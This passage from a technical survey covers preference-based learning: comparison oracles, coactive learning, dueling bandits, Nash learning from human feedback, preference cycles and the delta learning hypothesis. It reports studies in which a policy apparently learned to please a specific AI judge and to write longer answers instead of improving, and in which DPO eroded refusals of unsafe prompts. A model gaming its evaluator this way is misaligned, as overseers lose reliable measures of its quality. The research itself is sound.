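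This calculation assumes that grades and comparisons have the same underlying noise. If the evaluator's grades are noisier than their comparisons, as they were for distances between cities, comparisons could easily be more useful. Noisy measurements of the gradient would help much more than grades. For strongly convex objectives, T such measurements allow an error of order 1/T, so reducing the error tenfold takes only ten times as many measurements.

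Mistakes in close comparisons can also be useful. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026) proved in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* that when an objective is an average over many prompts, comparisons without mistakes can fail to show even the direction of improvement. Suppose a model receives two kinds of prompt equally often. Raising one of its parameters makes answers to the first kind 3 points worse and answers to the second kind 1 point better, so the change makes answers worse on average. If the effects were 1 point worse and 3 points better, the change would improve the average. In both situations, an evaluator who never errs prefers the lower setting on the first kind of prompt and the higher setting on the second, so no number of comparisons can show which way to move the parameter.

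Chen and colleagues show that if the chance of a mistake depends smoothly on the difference in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, an optimizer can use comparisons to estimate the gradient of the average up to a constant factor, and so its direction. But measuring the slope at one point requires comparing nearby points, and the answers are then almost random. Halving the error in the estimated gradient takes 8 or 16 times as many comparisons, depending on how smooth the objective is, and no method can improve on that rate.

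### Learning from slightly better answers

An evaluator can sometimes improve an output as well as choose between two. Someone who could not write the best possible summary of the migraine trials might still be able to improve one they are given. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies coactive learning, which uses this kind of feedback. In each round, the system presents an answer and the user returns a somewhat better one. The system never receives a grade, and the user's answer need not be the best available.

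Their simplest algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each answer by a list of numerical features, φ. It gives every feature a weight and presents the answer with the highest weighted total. After each correction it updates the weights, w:

new w = old w + φ(user's answer) − φ(system's answer)

Suppose each summary has two features, the number of disagreements between trials it mentions and its length in hundreds of words. The system presents a summary with features (1, 6), and the user returns one with features (2, 5). The update adds 1 to the weight on disagreements and subtracts 1 from the weight on length. Later summaries will tend to mention more disagreements in fewer words.

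The guarantee depends on how much the corrections help. Feedback is α-informative if each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the system's answer and the best one. If the system's answer is worth 60 points to the user and the best is worth 90, a correction must be worth at least 63 to meet this standard with α = 0.1. Any shortfall is called slack, ξ. A correction worth 61 has a slack of 2, and a mistaken correction worth 58 has a slack of 5.

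Regret is the difference in value between the best answer and the one that the system presented. Over T rounds, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

average regret ≤ (total slack) / (αT) + 2B‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where B is the greatest possible length of a feature list, treated as an arrow, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weights.

The proof resembles the argument about the memory in Richtárik and Mahran's method. The system always presents the answer that its current weights score highest, so a correction never points further along those weights, and their length grows no faster than √T. Each correction also moves the weights towards the user's true weights by exactly the amount of improvement. The total improvement therefore can't grow faster than √T either, so the average improvement per round must shrink. Since each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap, the gap must also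 shrink on average.

When every correction meets the α standard, the slack is zero and average regret falls towards zero, even if α is small. Smaller improvements slow learning down, and reducing α from 1 to 0.1 makes the regret bound ten times larger. In simulations with search rankings, the difference was much smaller than tenfold because many corrections were better than the standard required.

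Persistent mistakes are more damaging. If the slack averages 2 points per round and α is 0.1, the first term of the bound stays at 20 points however long training continues. Shivaswamy and Joachims saw regret level off above zero when they based the corrections on real relevance ratings, which did not fit the algorithm's linear formula exactly.

They also checked whether ordinary behaviour can supply useful corrections, using records of 16 students who answered questions with Google. They built a corrected ranking for each question by moving the student's clicked results to the top. According to human relevance ratings, this improved the ranking in about 60% of cases and made it worse in about 10%. The corrections remained accurate when students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order.

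### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner chooses both options in each comparison, whereas in coactive learning the user supplies one of them. The word "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, and researchers call the options arms. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) sets out the basic version, in which a table unknown to the learner gives the probability that each option beats each of the others. In every round the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. The goal is to find good options without wasting too many rounds on poor ones.

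When there are too many options to try them all, researchers often assume that an option's reward is a weighted sum of d features and that the winners follow the Bradley–Terry model. The regret in one round is the difference between the best reward and the average reward of the two chosen options. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reviews several algorithms whose total regret over T rounds is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, so their average regret per round falls as d/√T.

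The constant exceeds 22,000 if rewards range from −5 to 5, because the best option then beats the worst almost every time and the result gives very little information about how much better it is. Ben Yahmed and colleagues removed this constant from the main part of the bound with an algorithm that picks pairs in which both options look good but the difference between them is uncertain. They conclude that learning from preferences is then as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards. The constant remains in a part of the bound that matters less as the number of rounds grows.

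### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The guarantees depend on assumptions about the objective and about the evaluator's answers.

| Result | What the objective must be like | What the answers must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Golden-section search | one variable with a single valley | always correct |
| Richtárik and Mahran | smooth and convex | always correct, or correct often enough for repetition to fix |
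| Jamieson and colleagues | smooth and strongly convex | correct more often than not, with independent errors |
| Shivaswamy and Joachims | a weighted sum of known features | better than the system's answer, at least on average |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | a member of a known class of reward functions | random in the Bradley–Terry form |

All of them also assume a single stable objective. In training, different annotators may want different things, and Reflection AI's annotators changed their priorities as the model improved. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) notes that many results on dueling bandits assume transitivity, meaning that the options have a consistent order. If preferences are intransitive, there may be no best option to find. Scheinberg and Xiong use no numerical objective, but they still need a consistent order, and their guarantee of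 reaching the best point requires a form of convexity.

The training objectives of neural networks are not convex. Without convexity, theorists usually aim for a stationary point, where the gradient is almost zero. Such a point may be a good minimum, a poor one, or a flat spot from which the objective still falls in some directions. *Finding Stationary Points by Comparisons* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that needs on the order of d²/ε^1.5 comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, to visit a point where the gradient's length is at most ε. For a billion parameters, d² alone is 10¹⁸. The method also can't identify which visited point is stationary, because comparisons don't reveal the gradient's length. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the point that beats all the others, though it may not be stationary.

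The linear formula behind coactive learning also fails, since a neural network learns its own features and combines them in complicated ways. Ben Yahmed and colleagues allow much more general reward functions, but the true reward must still belong to the class the learner considers. Evaluators' errors are also often shared and persistent, like the lawyers' preference for longer answers.

Developers also use comparisons differently from the methods in these theorems. Richtárik and Mahran's optimizer compares two complete settings of the parameters, and it needs at least one comparison per parameter just to learn the signs of the slopes. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, too few to find those signs for even 1,000 parameters. These were enough because they trained a reward model, which then scored all the new behaviour the policy produced.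 With a reward model, the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how hard the evaluator's preferences are to predict, and much less on how many parameters the policy has.

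## What training on wins converges to

Developers can also train a model on wins without fitting a separate reward model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator compares them, and training rewards each answer by how many of the others it beat. Because the competing answers come from the same model, they improve as the model does. If the evaluator's comparisons follow one consistent order and every action has a predictable result, this training favours the best behaviour available. It can favour bad behaviour when outcomes depend on chance or when preferences form a cycle.

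### Rewarding an answer for its wins

Suppose the model writes eight summaries of the migraine trials. Each summary earns 1 point for every summary it beats and loses 1 for every summary that beats it. Its training signal is its total divided by 7, so a summary that beats five others and loses to two gets (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43. Training makes summaries with positive signals more likely and those with negative signals less likely. Since every win is also a loss for another summary, the signals always average zero, however good or bad the summaries are.

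Christiano's Arbital essay describes this update, which treats the opponent as fixed during each step. Swamy, Dann and colleagues built a complete training method on the same principle in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) extended it to tasks with a long series of actions. Several attempts start from the same situation, and at chosen moments the evaluator compares what happened in each attempt from then on. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Yu proved that the comparison method does the same on average, but with the reward replaced by how often it beats the rewards of the other attempts still running at that moment. The method also gives less weight to late moments that few attempts reach, because there is often nothing to compare.

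When actions have fixed results, the optimal policy is stable because training reverses any small shift towards a worse action. A policy with a better action available is unstable, because training makes that action more common once the policy starts trying it.

But training can make the best answer rarer for a while. Suppose a model gives the best answer, A, 1% of the time, a middling answer, B, 60% of the time and the worst answer, C, 39% of the time. A wins almost every comparison and has a signal of +0.99, while B has +0.38 and C has −0.61. But the model gives B so much more often that training strengthens B faster, and A's share falls at first. A's share grows once C has almost disappeared and B rarely meets a worse answer. Yu found temporary falls like this in 3.2% of 200,000 random cases.

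### Winning often and losing badly

Yu gives a simple example in which chance makes this training favour the worse option. One option always yields 0. The other yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, averaging 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1. An evaluator who sees one outcome of each prefers the gamble 90% of the time. The gamble's signal against the safe option is its wins minus its losses, 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training moves the policy towards the gamble. The policy never returns to the safe option, because that option still loses nine comparisons out of ten when the policy almost always gambles.

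A medical assistant could present the same gamble if nine in ten of its confident answers were slightly more helpful than cautious ones and the rest were dangerous.

Grading does not automatically solve the problem. Yu ran a similar test with five options, one of which won 90% of comparisons but did not have the highest average. Training on comparisons found the option with the highest average in none of 20 runs. Neither did group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that grades several outputs and rescales each group's grades to have the same spread, which shrinks a rare, enormous loss. Training on unscaled grades found the best option in all 20 runs. In another test, where the rewards were 1,000 times larger, it succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs, while training on comparisons succeeded in all 20.

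Comparing batches of outcomes would also help. If the evaluator compares ten outcomes of each option, the gamble wins only when all ten of its outcomes pay 1, which happens 35% of the time. But the evaluator must then recognise that one disaster outweighs nine small gains, which requires some sense of how large the gains and losses are, as well as how they rank.

### Which errors change the direction of training

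Evaluators make mistakes, and Yu worked out which kinds are most harmful. If a random 25% of comparisons are wrong, the average update still points the same way but is half as strong, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the mistakes are mostly between attempts of similar quality, clear comparisons keep almost all their weight. A tendency to pick the first attempt shown cancels out on average, as long as the order is unrelated to the actions.

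Yu tested these predictions on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. Policies trained on error-free comparisons scored 262 on average. When about a quarter of the comparisons were wrong, the average fell to 70 if the mistakes were random, but only to 258 if they were between close attempts and 250 if they came from position bias. For the random mistakes, Yu also added a critic, here a second network that learns from the same comparisons to predict which attempt will do better from its current situation. Subtracting the critic's predictions from the results removed some of the noise and raised the average from 70 to 259.

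These calculations do not cover bias towards a feature of the output itself, such as the lawyers' preference for longer answers in *JUDGMENTBENCH*.

### Comparisons against exact rewards

In most of Yu's experiments, a program that knew the true reward made the comparisons. The experiments therefore measure the loss from discarding the size of each difference in reward, not the loss from an evaluator's mistakes. The table shows average final scores on LunarLander and on HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses numerical rewards.

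| Training method | LunarLander | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 262 | 1,481 |
| Comparisons with a critic | 258 | 2,196 |
| Reward model fitted to the same comparisons, then PPO | 205 | 2,371 |
| GRPO with exact rewards for each step | 252 | 1,622 |
| PPO with exact rewards | 235 | 4,488 |

Training on comparisons did about as well as GRPO with exact rewards, though the HalfCheetah scores varied too much between runs to establish that the two are equivalent. PPO scored three times as high as training on comparisons on HalfCheetah. Exact rewards alone can't explain that lead, since GRPO had them too. PPO also learns how much reward to expect from each situation, and the critic trained on comparisons recovered only part of this benefit.

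The method also worked with far fewer comparisons. Comparing all the attempts at every tenth step used about 10% of the comparisons and kept nearly all of the performance on both tasks when there was no critic. Comparing one pair at every step used about 15%, but reduced performance on HalfCheetah by a fifth.

Yu then tested two Gemini models as judges, using written descriptions of LunarLander attempts. The weaker model agreed with the true reward on 65% of pairs when it compared the two descriptions directly and 57% when it scored each one separately. The stronger model agreed on 66% when comparing directly but 55% when scoring separately, because it gave so many descriptions a score of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs were tied.

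Both judges were almost always right when only one of the two spacecraft crashed. Some of their apparent errors were reasonable. In many attempts that ran out of time, the spacecraft was already standing still on both legs, but its engines were firing slightly, so the program gave no landing bonus. The judges' instructions specified only a gentle landing on the pad with little fuel, not that the engines had to be off.

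### Teaching a requirement the reward omits

The LunarLeft test used a real judge for training. Yu required the spacecraft to finish on the left half of the pad, which the original reward ignores. The weaker Gemini model read this requirement in plain language and ranked the attempts every 20 steps. Before training, the judge had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side.

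The policy nevertheless crashed in every episode of the first five training runs. An untrained policy almost always crashes, so the judge mostly compared one crash with another, and the descriptions left out the spacecraft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground. After Yu added these details, the policies in five new runs learned the requirement. On average, 99% of episodes without a crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for PPO trained on the original reward. But only 27% of all episodes ended in a landing, compared with 92% for policies trained on error-free comparisons at the same intervals. The judge was right about only 53% of pairs of similar crashes.

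Mistakes between close attempts did little harm in the noise test, where a quarter of the comparisons were wrong. In LunarLeft, most comparisons early in training were between close attempts, and 31% to 40% of the judge's comparisons disagreed with the true objective. An evaluator who can recognise the desired behaviour may still be unable to tell which of two failures is closer to it.

### When preferences form a cycle

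Some preferences have no single best option. Suppose three equally large groups of doctors rank summaries A, B and C of the migraine trials. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Each doctor is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If a policy mostly writes A, training on wins moves it towards C, then towards B, and then back to A.

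Christiano's essay on Arbital treats such preferences as a game in which two players each choose a summary, and the player whose summary the evaluator prefers wins. The minimax equilibrium, the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent, is to choose each summary a third of the time. An opponent who always plays A then ties against A, wins two-thirds of the comparisons with B and wins one-third of those with C, which averages to half if a tie counts as half a win. The same is true of an opponent who always plays B or C. Christiano argues that training on wins reaches this equilibrium if it converges.

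Training on wins may not converge. Swamy and colleagues proved that the average of all the policies produced during training approaches an equilibrium, but the latest policy may still be cycling.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, aim directly for the equilibrium. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Unlike a list of scores, it can represent a cycle. They then look for

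π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where π′ ranges over all rival policies. Such a policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival and is called a Nash equilibrium. Their algorithm trains against a blend of the current model and the initial one. For policies simple enough to store as a table, they proved that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of a slightly different game, which penalises departures from the initial model.

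Other guarantees also come with conditions. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that the latest policy can reach the equilibrium of the original game, provided some equilibrium gives every possible answer a nonzero probability. This condition fails if some answers are gibberish that loses to everything else. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that the standard method can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty for leaving the initial model weakens, because the policy tries too few new answers. Adding deliberate exploration prevents this.

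The equilibrium changes less than a reward model's choice when opinions shift slightly. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, each with one firm preference among three answers, whose preferences together form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and the policy trained on it chooses that answer every time. The Nash policy chooses the answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some randomness is unavoidable when no answer wins a majority against every other.

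### An unbeaten policy can still be a bad one

Christiano writes on Arbital that no alternative reliably outperforms any option chosen at the equilibrium, and that this is basically enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour. By his definition, one option reliably outperforms another if it does at least as well as the other against every plausible rival. No alternative reliably outperforms the gamble in this sense, even though the gamble has a worse average than the safe option.

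Cycles create another problem. Suppose summary C leaves out a warning that matters greatly to the first group's patients. The table shows each summary's value to each group of doctors, on a common scale.

| | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | −100 |
| Group 2 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Group 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 9 | −27 |

These values produce the same rankings as before, so the equilibrium still uses each summary a third of the time. The equilibrium's average value is −3, while always choosing A or always choosing B would give 9. Summary C passes Christiano's test because it beats A, and no comparison measures how much it harms the first group. If the doctors could grade the summaries on a common scale, those grades would rule C out.

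Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large such losses can be when users disagree. In the model, each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and β sets how sharply those choices respond to differences in value. In the worst case, the best possible policy gives users roughly β/2 times the average value that Nash learning does, or about ten times as much if β is 20. No other way of learning from such comparisons has a better worst case. Standard reward-model training and DPO lose at least about twice as much, and their loss can grow exponentially with β or without limit, depending on which pairs the developer compares.

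An unbeaten policy is also unbeaten only among the outputs that the model can produce and on the qualities that the evaluator notices.

### How often judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), AI judges compared answers from groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive for 4% to 8% of prompts, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from random choices, since two of the eight possible sets of results among three models are cycles.

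Other judges vary just as much in how often their preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a judge called JEV compared every pair of 80 responses and produced 639 cycles among 82,160 triples, or 0.8%.

Some of these cycles come from random mistakes in comparing close answers, which average out over many comparisons. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, although the ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent. In theory, a single policy's outputs should also contain few cycles, because Cebra and Strang (2022) proved that competitors with similar attributes have a consistent order if results depend smoothly on those attributes. Xu and colleagues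 found a higher rate of cycles among models with similar overall performance, but this is consistent with the proof because such models can still have very different attributes.

Collecting more comparisons does not remove cycles that come from real disagreement, like those among the three groups of doctors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single AI model can behave like a divided group, sometimes following one consistent order and sometimes another.

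In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) counted cycles in AI models' decisions about which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. They point out that the count cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

### Winning without getting better

Researchers who study coevolution found in the 1990s that win rates against changing opponents are a poor measure of progress. In their experiments, two populations of simulated players evolve by competing with each other. Cliff and Miller used pursuers and evaders controlled by neural networks. If a pursuer catches more evaders than its ancestors did, either the pursuers have improved or the evaders have got worse. If it catches the same number, both sides may have improved a great deal, or neither may have.

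Cliff and Miller therefore had the best player of each generation compete against the best opponents from every earlier one. Steady progress should produce bigger wins against older opponents, while a cycle should produce alternating bands of wins and losses.

In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) tried this method on two populations of 20 players that evolved to play rock-paper-scissors. When one population favoured paper, the other evolved towards scissors, and the first then evolved towards rock. A full cycle took about 40 generations. In every generation, selection favoured the players that did best against their current opponents, but neither population improved overall.

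This simple version produced the bands that Cliff and Miller had predicted, but results are often harder to interpret. Of 22 published charts Cartlidge and Bullock examined, eight showed progress, four showed none and ten showed an irregular patchwork, which could come from irregular cycles or random drift. Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current opponents, past opponents and new ones, and report that cycling is the most common outcome of these experiments.

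A series of wins can even make a player worse in every respect. Watson and Pollack explored cycles with simple games between numbers in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*. Suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the one that is higher on the number where the two are closest. The player (1, 8) beats (5, 6), because they are closer on the second number and 8 is higher than 6. Then (2, 5) beats (1, 8), because they are closer on the first number and 2 is higher than 1. After two wins, (2, 5) has replaced (5, 6), even though (5, 6) is higher on both numbers.

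Fixed opponents make win rates easier to interpret, but a policy can learn to beat those opponents without improving more generally. *Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write answers that an AI judge preferred to those of three other models. Each prompt had one opponent, usually a model with an Elo rating close to the policy's own. After 500 steps, the policy's win rate had risen from 33.4% to 51.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a different AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. A model trained by scoring each answer separately reached 49.0%. When AlpacaEval corrected for answer length, the policy's win rate rose only from 33.6% to 38.0%, even though training had given no reward to answers more than 300 words longer than the opponent's.

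In another run, Zhao and colleagues matched the policy almost exclusively with the opponent closest to it in rating. This gave the policy its highest Elo rating, 2,400, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 50.8% to 43.6% by step 900. They blame the fall on a decline in the main opponent, Qwen3-8B, which is hard to reconcile with their having generated all the opponents' answers in advance and reused them throughout. The policy may instead have learned what made that particular judge prefer its answers to Qwen3-8B's. AlpacaEval revealed the fall through comparisons with a different opponent and a different judge, without any absolute grades.

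## Improving a strong model from pairs of weaker outputs

In coactive learning, a user improves a system by returning answers slightly better than its own. Supervisors weaker than the system may have no better answer to give, but they may have two worse ones and know which is better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that such pairs can be enough, because the difference, or delta, between two weak answers can point towards improvement even if neither is as good as the model's own.

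The hypothesis is that preference tuning on some natural pairs of answers makes a model better than the better answer in the pair, even though that answer is no better than what the model already produces. Training the model to imitate that answer would therefore do harm or at best no good. The hypothesis does not predict that preference tuning will work on every pair whose better answer is this weak.

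### Three headings over two

In the simplest test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. They then trained copies of it either to imitate answers or, using DPO, to prefer one answer over another.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
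| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer 3 headings over a different answer with 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate three-heading answers lowered its heading count, while training it to prefer them to two-heading answers raised the count far above anything in the data. The last two rows show that DPO's effect on the count depends on what the pairs contain. But 81 headings is too many to be useful. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading because the pairs contained no information about how many were enough.

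The effect was much smaller when the pairs differed in general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model raised the average to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. Imitating its own answers lowered it to 62.7. (The B stands for billions of parameters.)

### Matching a recipe built on stronger models

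The main test adapted Tülu 3, an openly published recipe for training an 8B model. In the original recipe, models of up to 72B wrote the answers and GPT-4o chose between them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, or student, but used no judge. Instead, one small model wrote every preferred answer and a smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks. The student's average before this training was 57.2.

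| Preferred answers (writer's own average) | Rejected answers (writer's own average) | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Labelling the bigger model's answer as better matched GPT-4o's verdict on 80.5% of the pairs from the two larger Qwen models. When those pairs were relabelled with GPT-4o, the student averaged 62.9, so the disagreements did little harm.

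On some tasks, the teachers were stronger than their averages suggest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen 3B scored 63.1 and the student only 31.2, so the student's rise to 42.6 could have come from learning from a model that was better at math. The tasks on which both teachers scored below the student are better evidence that pairs of weaker outputs can improve a stronger model. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the 3B and 1.5B models scored 64.0 and 44.2, yet training on pairs of their outputs raised the student's score from 71.3 to 78.6. On school-level arithmetic problems, the 1.5B and 0.5B models scored 66.2 and 39.2, and the student's score rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

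### Why shared errors cancel

Geng and colleagues proved that the effect occurs in logistic regression, a much simpler system, which here learns to answer yes or no about points in d-dimensional space. A flat boundary separates the points whose correct answer is yes from those whose correct answer is no, and an arrow perpendicular to the boundary represents the correct rule. The student and the two teachers each have their own arrow, and the accuracy of each depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Accuracy is 100% at 0°, 80% at 36°, and 50% at 90°.

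Both teachers label every point x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Training moves the student's arrow towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's, which for a single point amounts to a push of

(better teacher's label − worse teacher's label) × x

If the teachers agree, the push is zero, so their shared mistakes have no effect. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction v = c − r, where c and r are the two teachers' arrows, each scaled to length 1. Since c points more towards the truth than r does, v points partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are poor.

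The rest of v is error, and it can make the student worse if it points the same way as the student's own error. Training is sure to help at first if

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀⟨s⊥, v⊥⟩ > 0

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student make with the truth. The vectors s⊥ and v⊥ are the parts of the student's arrow (scaled to length 1) and of v that are perpendicular to the truth, and the angle brackets measure how much those parts point the same way. In words, the benefit from the gap between the teachers must exceed the harm from reinforcing the student's existing error, but neither teacher has to be better than the student.

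In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated errors are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the harmful term is usually small. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is 80% accurate and its teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs meet the condition.

Meeting this condition guarantees some improvement, but not necessarily a large one. If all three errors in this example are at right angles to each other, the student peaks at about 80.2%, and training for too long lowers it towards 57%, below either teacher. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction. The student can then reach about 87%, and it stays at 85% even with endless training. This may be one reason two models from the same family make a good pair.

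Training on these pairs is dangerous when the student already has an error that the better teacher has more strongly than the worse one. Errors in random directions seldom line up like this, but those of language models may do so more often because the models learn from overlapping data.

### Pairs that make the student worse

To find out which pairs help, Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated the quality of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student improved more as the gap between the two models' ratings grew, up to about 0.55, but larger gaps brought no further benefit. Preferred answers from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, helped less than their gap would predict.

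Training the student to prefer answers from a 72B model over those from a 32B or 14B model made it worse than it was before. During this training, the student became less likely to write either answer in a pair. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

DPO permits this because of what its loss, the quantity that training reduces, leaves out:

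loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities that the model gives the preferred and rejected answers, π₀ is the same for the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is the curve that the Bradley–Terry model uses to turn a difference into a probability. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose the preferred answer falls from 20% to 10% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The preferred answer was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so the loss falls. But the model gives the preferred answer half as often as before, and answers that nobody compared have risen from 70% to 89%.

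Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is harmless if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one. But in their simplest experiments, where they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers, the probability often moved to answers with the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

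The cause resembles the cancellation in the theorem. A language model represents each word as a vector, and DPO pushes the model along the difference between the vectors for the two words. Subtracting one from the other removes the qualities they share, good as well as bad, so the negativity of "No" and "Never" largely cancels. Whatever remains, such as being short and common, may describe "Yes" just as well.

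The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had models write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on these prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The labels never favoured compliance over refusal, so the drop came from how DPO used the comparisons, and a more perceptive evaluator would not have prevented it.

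Razin and colleagues devised a score for how similarly the model represents two answers internally, and found that the most similar pairs caused the most displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs that were least similar raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer also kept that probability from falling, but raised refusals less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data and proposes a modified version of DPO. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) showed that a small training step makes an answer more likely only when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the model's current probabilities. An answer that wins often can therefore still become less likely if those probabilities imply that it wins even more often.

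### What later experiments found

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning to build its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a 7B reasoning model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when it imitated answers by Qwen3 32B, but rose to 72.9 when it learned to prefer them to answers by Qwen3 0.6B. This shows that the contrast between answers helped, but it does not test whether weak answers can improve a stronger model, because Qwen3 32B itself scored 83.2. Learning from the contrast also lowered the score for following precise instructions from 79.7 to 75.2.

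Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, came closer to the original claim. They trained an 8B reasoning model to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's. It improved about as much as when it was trained with solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had checked for correctness. Training it to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

Lee and colleagues also paired correct and incorrect solutions by a single 4B model in all four possible ways. Every version raised the student's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when incorrect solutions were preferred to correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning and not the final answer. But they did not show that the incorrect solutions they preferred were better reasoned, so part of the gain may come from DPO on this kind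 of text, whichever solution is labelled better. Reversing the pairs lowered performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments, which counts against that explanation for their results.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found much weaker effects in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Training a 1B model on the original data, in which an AI judge had ranked answers by many models, improved it by 4.80 points on average. When a single pair of models wrote all the answers instead, the average change was −0.14 points across several such pairs.

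Their explanation is that a fixed pair gives the student a shortcut. If the better model has a habit with probability p_c and the worse model has it with probability p_r, a rule that looks only at that habit picks the preferred answer with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

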